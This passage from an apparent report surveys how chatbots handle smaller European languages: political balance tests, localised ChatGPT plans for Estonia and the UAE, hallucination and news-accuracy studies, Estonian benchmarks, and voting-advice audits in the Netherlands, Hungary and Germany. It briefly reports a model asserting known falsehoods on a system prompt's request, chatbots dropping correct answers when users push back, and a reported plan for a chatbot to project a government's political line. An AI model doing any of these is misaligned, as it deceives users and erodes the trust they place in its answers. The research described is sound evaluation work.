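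Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. It refused 2.1% of the prompts, down from 5.1%. According to Anthropic, the even-handedness gain came from humorous stories that argue a political position and from requests to persuade the user of something.

The system card gives neither the language of the prompts nor the country whose politics they cover. When Anthropic published the method in November 2025, it explained that it had designed the test around political debate in the United States. OpenAI's test of political bias, published a month earlier, also began with American English. Neither company's score is evidence of how its models handle Danish or Hungarian politics.

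Translating the prompts wouldn't be enough to fix this. Paired prompts suit a contest between two camps, but Denmark usually has ten or more parties in parliament, and a position often has several rivals. The grader also compares the two replies with each other, not with what the parties actually propose, so a model that invented equally detailed programmes for two Latvian parties could pass. This seldom matters for American politics, because leading models are trained on an enormous amount of text about both sides, but it matters much more for a party with a few thousand members and a website in Latvian.

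The system card's election tests are about misuse. Anthropic wrote 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, based on patterns in real use. On the API, Mythos 5.1 gave a harmful answer to about one in 300 of the harmful prompts and refused none of the harmless ones. Anthropic also ran longer conversations in which a simulated user pushed towards something harmful. Mythos 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout 90% of these on the API, and Fable 5.1 throughout 88% on claude.ai. A separate set of conversations covers influence operations, including requests to adapt a state's propaganda for new audiences. These tests are relevant to a country worried about foreign interference, although Anthropic doesn't say which languages the election prompts were in. But a model that refuses to write a fake message about polling stations could still tell a Latvian voter the wrong day for early voting.

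### Tests by governments and outside researchers

Government AI safety institutes, led by Singapore's, ran a joint exercise to develop a common method for testing safety across languages and to compare model judges with human graders. They tested two open models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. The EU took part, but French was the only European language apart from English. The institutes did not test ChatGPT or Claude, so the exercise provides no direct evidence on the assistants that most Latvians or Slovenians use.

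Some outside researchers have tested more languages than the laboratories report. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) describes an 18-language assessment that included models from OpenAI and Google. Both companies have since released newer models, and such outside tests need repeating with each generation.

### What a localised ChatGPT may change

Differences between languages can also be deliberate. OpenAI is exploring local versions of ChatGPT with governments under a programme called OpenAI for Countries. Its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) sets out rules for these versions. The rules come from OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave.

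Some of OpenAI's commitments apply wherever anyone deploys its models. The company promises not to let them enable mass surveillance, persecution or terrorism, or be used to manipulate people or erode participation in civic life. It makes further commitments for products it provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Localising these products may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". A Latvian version could address people more formally and use examples from Latvian schools, but it could not describe the governing coalition more favourably than the global version does.

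OpenAI promises that if the law requires it to leave something out, ChatGPT will tell the user in each affected reply what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. The company also promises to identify anything it adds. Suppose a country bans publishing opinion polls in the last days before an election. If a user asked about the race, ChatGPT would have to say that it had left out the polling figures because of that law, so the user could look for them elsewhere.

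This covers only changes OpenAI makes on purpose. No notice will appear when a Latvian answer differs from the English one because the model lacks knowledge or is weak in Latvian, and OpenAI's statement doesn't mention any test that would find such differences.

The limit to consumer products also matters when a ministry builds its own assistant on OpenAI's technology. The universal bans still apply, and the ban on manipulation should rule out a crude propaganda bot, but it is much less clear that the promise about the balance of facts applies.

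OpenAI has also reorganised the Model Spec since February. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) lists the five values the guidance now follows: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The February promises fit under honesty and transparency. But faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and in a national version some of that intent belongs to the government that commissioned it. The February promise is strong if the rule about facts is one of those boundaries, but if the rule is only a default, a government could ask OpenAI to relax it.

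### The pilot in Estonian schools

The only pilot OpenAI named in February is in Estonia. The company was adapting ChatGPT Edu, its version for schools and universities, to the local curriculum and teaching methods. By May, OpenAI (2026) counted more than 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers using the service. Estonia's education ministry leads the project through the AI Leap foundation.

OpenAI is studying the effects on learning together with AI Leap, the University of Tartu and Stanford, and has committed to publishing the findings. Its May update gives the number of Estonian users but no results from the study. For Slovakia, another country in the same education programme, the update cites an early survey in which more than nine in ten educators reported higher productivity. Reported productivity doesn't measure how accurate or safe the Slovak answers are.

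Even a good result from the Estonian study might leave those questions open. Pupils could learn more mathematics with ChatGPT while it handled a message about self-harm worse in Estonian than in English, or refused harmless questions about the Soviet occupation. OpenAI's two announcements give no refusal rate, over-refusal rate or measure of political balance for the Estonian version, though they show no sign of a fault either. The schools would be a good place to check for such problems, since thousands of Estonian-speaking teachers already use the service and could grade a sample of its replies without a model judge.

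### The reported version for the United Arab Emirates

OpenAI's rule about facts is harder to keep where a government wants a say over political content. Three days after the February statement, eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) relayed a report by the news site Semafor that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, on a version for the United Arab Emirates. The plan was to train the existing model further to speak the local dialect fluently and follow content restrictions in line with Emirati law and values. One person involved told Semafor that a key goal was for the chatbot to "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's".

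The only source for that claim is one unnamed person. According to the same account, OpenAI also plans to keep offering the standard ChatGPT in the country, adjust it only where Emirati law restricts content, and tell users when a legal limit affects their request. Telling users would be consistent with the February promise to disclose omissions.

The political line conflicts with the February rules, at least for a product that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. A chatbot can describe the monarchy's position accurately without adopting it. To project that position as its own, it would have to stress some facts and play down others, which changes their balance. The unnamed person may have been describing what the Emirati side wanted rather than what OpenAI had agreed to. Or G42 might run the service, in which case the rules for OpenAI's own consumer products might not apply. OpenAI has a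 financial reason to be accommodating, since MGX, an investment firm backed by G42, bought a stake in the company in October 2025.

A European government might use the same method to get better Estonian or Slovenian. Further training can teach a model a dialect and a political line from the same example replies, and a user may notice only the dialect. Instructions alone can also have some effect. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to assert things it knew to be false when a system prompt asked it to and it judged the harm to be low. If the standard ChatGPT stays available in the Emirates, anyone there could ask both versions the same question and compare the answers.

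## Factual accuracy across European languages, news answers and Estonian exams

A chatbot could refuse every dangerous request in Danish and still answer other questions falsely. It might misreport a document the user has pasted in, get this week's news wrong, or know too little about Denmark. Researchers have tested for each of these failures in smaller European languages, but their methods differ too much for error rates to be compared across studies.

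### Sticking to a supplied text

Suppose a user pastes a Danish article into a chatbot and asks when a bridge opened. The date is in the article, so the model has to understand Danish but needn't know anything about Denmark. If it gives a date the article doesn't support, researchers call the mistake a faithfulness hallucination. An answer can be faithful to the article and still be false if the article is wrong.

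In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) measured how often models make this mistake. Their benchmark, MultiWikiQHalluA, uses Wikipedia articles and questions whose answers appear word for word in the text. Checking thousands of answers by hand in dozens of languages would take far too long, so they trained detectors to check them.

The dataset for each language began with 5,000 questions and correct answers. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote a false but plausible version of each answer by changing a fact, a date or a number, and marked the changed words. Most of the changes were meant to be subtle. A small language model was then trained on the correct and false answers to 4,000 of the questions to label each token as supported or unsupported by the article, and tested on the other 1,000.

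Thoresen and Smart generated false answers in 215 languages and built detectors for 30 European ones, but have published hallucination rates for only four. The table gives the share of answers in which the detector flagged at least one token.

| Model | Parameters | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
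| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Cogito-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 70 billion | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

Every model did best in English and worst in Icelandic. Increasing model size helped a lot at first. Within the Qwen3 family, going from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters cut the Danish rate from 52% to 12%. Beyond that the gains were small, and the 70-billion model was no better than the 32-billion one in Icelandic.

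But some of the flagged answers were probably correct. The detectors labelled about 90% of tokens correctly in Danish and 89% in German, and Thoresen and Smart report no accuracy figures for Icelandic or English. They warn that false alarms may inflate the rates, particularly in languages where the training data are noisier. Models also tend to split words in smaller languages into more tokens, which may give the detector more chances to raise a false alarm on an Icelandic answer than on the same answer in English.

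Suppose, for illustration, that the Icelandic detector catches 90% of the bad answers but also flags 15% of the good ones. A model that hallucinated in 4% of its answers would then have a measured hallucination rate of 18%, the same as Cogito-Qwen-32B. Most of that model's apparent gap between Icelandic and English would come from the detector. The same detector would barely change the result for the smallest model, whose true rate would still be about 60%.

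So detector errors are unlikely to explain the smallest model's very high Icelandic rate, but the larger models' Icelandic rates could be mostly false alarms. The difference between Danish and German is easier to trust, because the two detectors did almost equally well on their tests. Qwen3-14B's gap, 12% in Danish against 4% in German, is large for 1,000 questions, but the 70-billion-parameter model's 8% against 6% could easily be chance. Even the Danish and German detectors have only been shown to catch mistakes that GPT-5-mini made on purpose, which may not resemble the mistakes models make by accident. Having Icelandic and Danish readers check a few hundred answers would settle much of this uncertainty.

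### What the broadcasters found

News is a harder test because the chatbot has to find the text as well as read it. The largest study of news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), came from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The 14 languages included Lithuanian, Czech, Finnish, Norwegian and Georgian. Journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

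They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, a serious sourcing problem in 31% and a major accuracy problem in 20%. A sourcing problem could be a link to a page that didn't support the claim, or no link at all. The 45% therefore includes both false statements and true ones that a reader couldn't check, in proportions that differ a lot by assistant. The last column of this table uses counts from the study's appendix and leaves out misquotations, which the journalists graded separately.

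| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini had by far the most problems overall but the fewest serious factual errors. It often wrote "according to" a broadcaster without linking to anything from that broadcaster. The wording of the questions may have encouraged this, since each one began by asking the assistant to use a named broadcaster's material where possible. Few ordinary users would write that, so sourcing problems may be less common in ordinary use than in the study.

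### Did language make no difference?

The EBU's press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) says that assistants misrepresent news 45% of the time "regardless of language or territory". But the full report warns that the researchers did not design the study to compare countries or languages, and it shows that results varied widely.

The Finnish broadcaster Yle graded answers in both Finnish and Swedish, so there were 23 sets of answers, each from one broadcaster in one language. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% in the best set to 67% in the worst. The share with accuracy problems ranged from 8% to 40%. The report doesn't name the broadcasters at either end of these ranges.

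Each set had only about 120 answers, so some variation is due to chance. But if the true rate were 45% everywhere, nearly all the sets would have fallen between about 36% and 54%. The actual range is more than twice as wide, so something besides chance made the results differ.

Differences between broadcasters' results need not come from language. The German broadcaster DW asked its questions in English, and DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) reports significant problems in 53% of answers and accuracy problems in 29%. The BBC, also asking in English, found significant problems in 37%, which is 16 points lower, though its figure includes some extra questions of its own. Each broadcaster graded its own answers, so DW's journalists may have graded more strictly, or the assistants may have had more trouble finding DW's articles. The organisers briefed all the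 journalists in the same way but acknowledge that differences in judgement probably remained.

The study does support the weaker claim that significant problems occurred in every language tested. Even in the best set, they affected about a quarter of the answers. Some mistakes appeared in several languages. RNZ (2025) reported that, weeks after Pope Francis had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him, ChatGPT named Francis as Pope when Yle asked, as did Copilot and Gemini when Dutch broadcasters asked. An assistant answering DW in English named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz took over.

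We can't tell from the published figures whether Lithuanian or Czech users get worse answers than English-speaking ones. To find out, the EBU could publish all 23 results and have bilingual journalists grade the same answers from two countries. The EBU's count of answers with no direct links to sources, which doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, offers one clue. Such answers were significantly less common in English than across all languages.

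The 30 shared questions are also a poor test of local knowledge, because the organisers picked stories that most of the broadcasters had covered, such as the American tariffs and the Myanmar earthquake. The question closest to one European country's politics was "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", and 40% of the answers to it had significant problems, not counting sourcing. In one answer, Gemini told the Swedish broadcaster SVT that SVT was among Orbán's critics, when SVT had only reported on the criticism. Some broadcasters added questions on national issues, but the headline figures exclude those answers.

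The results are now well over a year old. The BBC's share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% in its own earlier round to 37% in this one, so the assistants were already improving. The EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, July 2026) still cites the 2025 figures, which suggests that no second international round had appeared by then.

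### What models know about Estonia

Researchers in Tallinn have tested knowledge of one small country much more directly. Lillepalu and Alumäe (2025), in *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark*, gave 26 chat models seven tasks built from Estonian material, with no translation. Two of the tasks test factual knowledge. One has 1,614 multiple-choice questions from Estonian national exams set between 2003 and 2024, in subjects that include physics, history, civic studies and Estonian as a second language. The other has 800 questions from an Estonian quiz board game, most of them about Estonia. A typical one asks on which island the Nargen Opera usually holds its concerts. (The answer is Naissaar.)

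| Model | National exams | Estonian trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.7% | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 90.5% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 90.0% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.6% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.0% | 63.5% |
| Kimi-K2 (open) | 88.0% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (open) | 81.7% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | 54.2% | 38.5% |
| EstLLM 8B (open) | 57.5% | 58.6% |

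The first seven models in the table score within three points of each other on the exams but are 29 points apart on the trivia. Gemini 2.0 Flash matched GPT-4o on the exams and trailed it by more than 13 points on the trivia. Its Estonian is evidently good enough to pass school exams, many of which cover the same physics and biology as exams anywhere, so its weakness is in facts about Estonia.

Some of the exam papers may also have been in the models' training data, which would inflate those scores. The trivia questions are less likely to have been in that data, because the researchers had to scan them from 400 printed cards.

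The trivia scores are generous too, since a model that doesn't know the answer can guess. The examples that Lillepalu and Alumäe print have four options. If all the questions do, a model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at random will score

$$
k+\frac{1-k}{4}
$$

on average. By that formula, Gemini 2.0 Flash's 63.5% means it knew about 51% of the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro knew about 85% and the small Llama about 18%. Real guesses are seldom random, as a model can often rule out an option or two, so the true shares may be lower still.

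EstLLM's results show how separate knowledge about Estonia is from knowledge of school subjects. EstLLM is the small Llama after further training meant to improve its Estonian. That training added 20 points on the trivia but only about 3 on the exams. With 8 billion parameters, EstLLM beat the 405-billion-parameter Llama on questions about Estonia but remained far behind it on school subjects.

A newer model isn't always better. Claude Sonnet 4 scored almost 18 points lower on the trivia than the older Sonnet 3.7 and made more mistakes with Estonian word endings. The researchers set the newer commercial models to reason as little as possible before answering, which may have held some of them back. All these models now have successors, and today's leading models may do considerably better. Still, an Estonian school or ministry that upgrades its chatbot can't assume that the new model will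 know more about Estonia, even if it is better in other ways.

### What translated tests miss

A translated test would have missed most of this. Lillepalu and Alumäe cite an analysis that found that 28% of MMLU exam questions need culturally sensitive knowledge, and that about 85% of those with a geographical focus concern North America or Europe. The questions about Europe are unlikely to cover Estonian islands.

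Native tests also seem to predict users' opinions of a model better than translated tests do. Lillepalu and Alumäe cite research in which scores on a locally written Chinese exam correlated at 0.68 with human judgements, compared with 0.47 to 0.49 for translated versions. The difference was smaller in Korean, where the correlation was 0.94 for native tests and 0.86 for translated ones.

Lillepalu and Alumäe ran a similar check in Estonian. People chose the better answer from pairs of anonymous answers to 57 open questions, ten of them written specially about Estonia. Across the 12 models compared, exam scores had a correlation of 0.86 with people's preferences. The correlation was only 0.44 for news summaries, which the researchers scored automatically by their overlap with a reference summary.

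The researchers then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge the same comparisons. Its scores for the models had a correlation of 0.94 with the human scores, and it didn't favour its own answers, ranking them third where the human judges had ranked them first. Using a model as a judge could therefore help people grade Estonian answers at lower cost. But checking a claim about Estonian history is harder than choosing the more helpful of two answers. A judge without the relevant fact can't catch the error, so it needs a trusted answer to compare against, like those on the quiz cards.

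### How web search changes the problem

A user with a question about the Nargen Opera can now let the chatbot search the web, so the model doesn't need to have learned the answer in training. It has to find a page that contains the answer and report it correctly. The main risk is now finding the wrong page rather than lacking the knowledge.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured how much accuracy varies by language. Every day for two weeks in February 2026, they made multiple-choice questions from that day's articles on six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. They gave the 2,100 questions to six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, with search switched on.

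The best four models got more than 90% right. In a separate test, turning search off lowered accuracy from 89–97% to 51–61%. Multiple choice also made the task easier. On one day's questions, accuracy dropped from 87% to about 70% when the models had to write their own answers.

Of the 1,497 errors, 39% occurred because the search found nothing useful, and another 33% because it found a page on the right topic with different details. For example, when asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, the models gave the 10 to 12% they found in English shipping sources instead of the 7% in the BBC's Hindi article. In only 3% of errors, the model found the right page but misread it.

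This happened most in Hindi, where accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other five languages. When answering in Hindi, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Part of the gap arose because the BBC's Hindi service covers more local stories, which are harder in every language. But a gap remained when Suzgun and colleagues compared stories on the same topic.

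The study did not include Estonian or Slovenian, so it is uncertain how much of this applies to them. Results for French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish were all within about two points of English, which suggests that chatbots do not generally do worse outside English. But those are large languages with plenty of news online. Hindi is also an unusual case, because India has a huge English-language press that can crowd out Hindi pages in a search. Estonia has much less news in English, so a chatbot there might fall back on English sources less often and more often find nothing. Suzgun and colleagues found that searches most often found nothing when they involved very local details and little-known names, and much of a small country's politics would fit that description.

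The broadcasters' study includes one direct report from a smaller language. Georgia's public broadcaster asked the assistants to use its website and found that most answers drew on English-language summaries instead.

Access to news sites matters as well as ranking. Many of the EBU's broadcasters normally block AI companies from reading their websites but temporarily lifted the blocks for the study, so the assistants had better access to reliable news than usual. The BBC also tries to keep AI companies out, and three of the six models that Suzgun and colleagues tested almost never cited it. Those models usually found the same facts elsewhere because many other outlets cover the same stories. In a country with only a handful of serious newsrooms, a block by the public broadcaster could leave a chatbot with little to read except party websites and foreign coverage, which is especially worrying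 before an election.

Better search would therefore probably help small languages more than a smarter model would. A developer could have the chatbot search in the user's language first, give extra weight to local outlets on local questions, and pay national broadcasters for access. The chatbot would still have to answer faithfully from the pages it finds. Thoresen and Smart set models this same task, and the larger ones may have failed in around one Danish answer in ten.

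### Does honesty carry over?

Accuracy is only part of honesty, since an honest model also admits when it lacks the facts. Researchers look at three related behaviors. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. It abstains when it declines to guess. It avoids sycophancy, which is agreeing with users to please them, if it keeps a correct answer when a user insists on a false one.

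The broadcasters' results suggest that assistants rarely abstain. Across 3,113 questions, the EBU counted 17 refusals, or 0.5%, down from 3% in the earlier BBC round. About a fifth of the answers to the shared questions had major accuracy problems, so the assistants made many claims they should have left out. The refusal count excludes answers that expressed doubt, and the EBU doesn't break it down by language.

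Some answers were confident when they should have admitted ignorance. When the Georgian broadcaster asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on the broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not. This mistake is more likely where there is little local coverage, because searches more often find nothing.

False claims in users' questions cause more errors. Suzgun and colleagues changed small details in questions about real news events so that each question contained a false assumption, as it might if a user misremembered the story. Models that had scored between 88% and 96% on normal questions scored between 19% and 70% on these. The most easily misled model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Noticing the error and finding the right answer were partly separate skills. The model that was best at noticing caught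 80% of the false details, but another that caught 59% gave more correct answers because it was better at finding the right source.

Euronews' *Can we trust AI to guide climate policy?* (November 2026) reported that chatbots can also abandon correct answers about climate when users challenge them.

Accuracy may depend on who is asking, even within one language. Suzgun and colleagues cite an experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which chatbots gave less accurate answers to users with weaker English or from outside the United States. An Estonian who switches to English for a better answer might therefore lose some of the benefit.

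These results show that the honesty problems exist in large languages, but not whether they are worse in small ones. Neither the EBU nor Suzgun and colleagues report how often models abstain or resist false claims in Estonian, Latvian, Slovenian, Danish or Hungarian. Thoresen and Smart's detectors flag unsupported words whether or not the model sounded sure of them.

The Estonian benchmark doesn't measure whether models admit ignorance either. Its exam and trivia prompts require the model to reply with only a letter, so a model would sometimes score higher by guessing than by admitting it didn't know. One other task comes closer. Models must name the people speaking in a radio programme, with instructions not to take unnecessary risks because accuracy matters more than a complete list. But Lillepalu and Alumäe publish a single score that combines wrong names with missing ones, so it doesn't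 show whether the models followed those instructions.

A proper test would have to measure a model's lack of knowledge separately from its failure to admit it. For example, a model might be asked 100 questions about Britain in English and 100 about Estonia in Estonian, with "I don't know" allowed as an answer. In English it gets 90 right, answers "I don't know" to 8 and gets 2 wrong. In Estonian it gets 60 right, answers "I don't know" to 8 and gets 32 wrong. The number of "I don't know" answers is the same, but they account for 80% of the questions it didn't get right in English and only 20% in Estonian.

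The 800 trivia questions would be a good place to start. Researchers could let the model decline to answer, ask how confident it is, and repeat each question in English. They could then add a false detail to each question, such as the wrong island for the Nargen Opera, and count how often the model corrects it.

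## Voting advice from chatbots in the Netherlands and Hungary

Some people now ask chatbots which party to vote for. To answer well, a chatbot has to know which local parties are standing, what each one wants and how that compares with the user's views. In a Dutch survey described in the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025), 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

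Auditors in the Netherlands and Hungary have checked this kind of advice against voting advice applications, the online questionnaires that match voters to parties.

### How a voting advice application computes a match

The makers of an application choose a set of policy questions, record each party's position on them and put the same questions to the user. The program then works out how far the user is from each party. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, use a formula of this kind in a study of German voters:

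$$
\text{match}_j=-\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,\lvert x_i-z_{ij}\rvert
$$

*K* is the number of issues, *x_i* is the voter's position on issue *i*, *z_ij* is party *j*'s position on it, and *w_i* is how much the voter cares about issue *i*. A perfect match scores zero, and every disagreement lowers the score. Here is an invented voter with two parties to choose from. Positions run from 1 to 11 and importance from 1 to 5.

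| Issue | Importance | Voter | Party A | Party B | Weighted gap, A | Weighted gap, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and services (11 = more of both) | 1 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Immigration (11 = tightest limits) | 5 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 5 | 20 |
| Climate (11 = growth comes first) | 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | | | | | 16 | 23 |

Party A is the better match, with a score of −16 against Party B's −23, because it is close to the voter on immigration, the issue the voter cares about most. If all three issues counted equally, Party B would be the better match, with a total gap of 6 against Party A's 9. Two applications that weight issues differently can therefore recommend different parties to the same person, and neither recommendation settles how that person should vote. But each application always gives the same result for the same answers, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

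Auditors can avoid arguments about weights by giving their imaginary voter exactly the same positions as a real party. The gap between voter and party is then zero on every issue, so the party gets a perfect score whatever the weights.

### The Dutch test

Before the general election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat. It gave the chatbots voter profiles and compared their voting advice with that of two established applications, Kieskompas and StemWijzer.

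According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), the chatbots put one of two parties first in over 56% of cases, whatever the user asked. The two were the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, and GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats. One chatbot put them first in over 80% of cases. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives about 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. D66, the liberal party that later won the most votes, came first much less often.

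The 56% figure for those two parties is too high whether the profiles were split equally among parties or in line with the previous election, in 2023. With an equal split among ten parties, the two should come first in 20% of cases, and with a split that followed the 2023 election, they should come first in about 39%.

The results for some other parties are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the mix. The chatbots hardly ever recommended the CDA (Christian democrats), the SGP (orthodox Protestants), the farmers' party BBB or DENK, which appeals mainly to voters with a migrant background. DutchNews.nl reports that this happened even when a profile matched one of these parties exactly. A voting advice application would have put the matching party first every time.

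### The Hungarian test

Hungary voted on 12 April 2026. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 53.2% of the vote and 71% of the seats, ending 16 years of rule by Viktor Orbán's Fidesz. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026), a human rights group, reports that Fidesz and its ally KDNP won 38.6% of the vote and the far-right Mi Hazánk won 5.6%. No other party won a seat.

About three weeks earlier, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a Berlin-based campaign group known as Liberties, had tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting advice application, supplied the positions of the five parties with national lists. The researchers turned these into five voter profiles, each with beliefs that matched one party exactly. One prompt listed the beliefs and asked whom the user should vote for, and another asked for a percentage match with each party. The researchers ran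 each combination of prompt, profile and chatbot ten times, for a total of 200 answers. They used clean browser sessions with Hungarian settings and a Hungarian connection, and two people coded the answers independently. Voksmonitor had not yet opened to the public, so the chatbots couldn't look up the result there.

Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), a preliminary report published five days before the election, covers the profiles for the two main parties. Each row below covers ten answers given when the user asked directly for advice.

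| Chatbot | Profile | Right party came first | Answer mentioned Tisza | Answer included parties not standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Fidesz | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| ChatGPT | Tisza | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini | Fidesz | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Gemini | Tisza | 1 | 7 | 10 |

Gemini recognised the Fidesz profile every time and the Tisza profile once. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in a thousand tries. The gap for ChatGPT is less certain, and ChatGPT did poorly even with the Fidesz profile. But the test repeated one profile per party ten times instead of using ten different voters, and the models might have recognised a differently worded Tisza profile more often.

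The full report followed in July. According to GMX's *AI chatbots give 'inaccurate and unreliable' voting advice*, ChatGPT failed to recommend Tisza in 90% of cases, which would mean it did so in one case in ten rather than none. According to the same article, 96% of all the answers mentioned parties that were not on the national ballot.

ChatGPT named the Democratic Coalition (DK) as the closest match in half its answers to the Tisza profile. DK is a small party that, according to polls, had no real chance of reaching the 5% needed to enter parliament. It won no seats, so a Tisza supporter who followed this advice would have wasted their vote. ChatGPT also pointed users towards Momentum, which wasn't standing in the election.

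When the user asked for percentages, ChatGPT left Tisza out altogether. The next table shows how often each party received a score across the Fidesz and Tisza profiles combined.

| Party | Standing in 2026 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tisza | yes | 0% | 90% |
| Fidesz | yes | 90% | 95% |
| DK | yes | 90% | 100% |
| Mi Hazánk | yes | 70% | 45% |
| MKKP | yes | 5% | 40% |
| Momentum | no | – | 100% |

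The scores were also unstable. For the same Fidesz prompt, ChatGPT gave a match with the Socialist party, MSZP, of 25–35% one time and 60–70% another. Gemini sometimes put nearly all the opposition parties at the same distance from the Fidesz profile, despite the large differences between them. A user who asked only once could not notice either problem.

Liberties also criticises the chatbots for ignoring tactical voting, local candidates and the relative importance of issues. These faults are much less serious than the missing party. Part of the criticism also applies to voting advice applications, which generally match on policy and leave tactics to the voter. The prompts didn't state which issues mattered most, so the chatbots had little basis for weighting them.

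### What the fact-checkers found

In *Before and after the Hungarian elections*, published by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), Hungarian fact-checkers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok about campaign claims made by Fidesz and Tisza. They counted how often the chatbots repeated inaccurate claims and how many answers gave specific voting advice.

| Chatbot | Answers repeating Fidesz errors | Answers repeating Tisza errors |
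|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0 | 1 |
| Copilot | 0 | 5 |
| Gemini | half | 1 |
| Grok | 5 of 8 | 1 |

The four chatbots repeated nine errors in Fidesz's favour and eight in Tisza's, assuming that Gemini gave eight answers about Fidesz, as Grok did. Copilot's errors all favoured Tisza, while most of Gemini's and Grok's favoured Fidesz, so the chatbots had no common lean. With so few questions, these differences may reflect the particular claims that the fact-checkers chose.

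ChatGPT made only one mistake here, yet it almost never mentioned Tisza when Liberties asked for voting advice. The questions here were about a party's claim, while the Liberties questions required ChatGPT to work out which parties were relevant. It might also have searched the web more often for one kind of question than the other. So a chatbot can answer questions about a new party accurately and still leave it out of voting advice.

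### A comparison with Germany

Germany is a useful comparison because its language and politics are far better covered in training text than Hungary's. Atkinson and Saproza used a survey of 6,022 people who had voted in the federal election of February 2025. It recorded each person's position on taxes and services, on immigration, and on climate, and how important they considered each issue. The researchers gave this information to Gemini 3 Flash in files of 20 people at a time and asked which party each person should vote for. They compared the advice with the person's actual vote and with the choice of the formula above, using party positions from a survey of political scientists.

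For just over half the voters, Gemini recommended a party closer to their views on the three issues than the one they had voted for. It recommended the same party to just over a third, and a worse match to about 12%. The improvement was greater among people with little interest in politics or less formal education. These people most need advice, but voting advice applications tend not to reach them.

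This comparison is biased in Gemini's favor, though. People also vote on candidates, past performance and many other issues, so almost any sensible way of matching on three issues will find many of them a party closer to their views on those three. Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge this. They also list each person's actual vote among the columns they kept for the files, although they write elsewhere that Gemini received only preferences and priorities. If Gemini did receive the votes, they may have influenced its advice.

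In the stricter comparison with the formula, Gemini chose the same party for 68% of voters. When it erred, it usually chose the wrong party on the correct side of politics. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, compared with the formula's 19%, mostly in place of the centre-right CDU/CSU and the liberal FDP. It recommended the left-wing Die Linke to fewer than 2%, compared with the formula's 5%, usually choosing the centre-left SPD instead. It hardly ever recommended the BSW, a party founded in 2024 that is left-wing on the economy and restrictive on immigration.

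The files contained mostly numbers, so poor German is unlikely to explain these errors. A model can evidently give skewed advice even in a large, well-documented country. That makes it harder to attribute the Hungarian results to language alone, though the German test was much easier. Gemini had three numbered positions to use, and Atkinson and Saproza's voters seldom matched any party exactly, so many had two or three reasonable options.

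### Why the chatbots missed some parties

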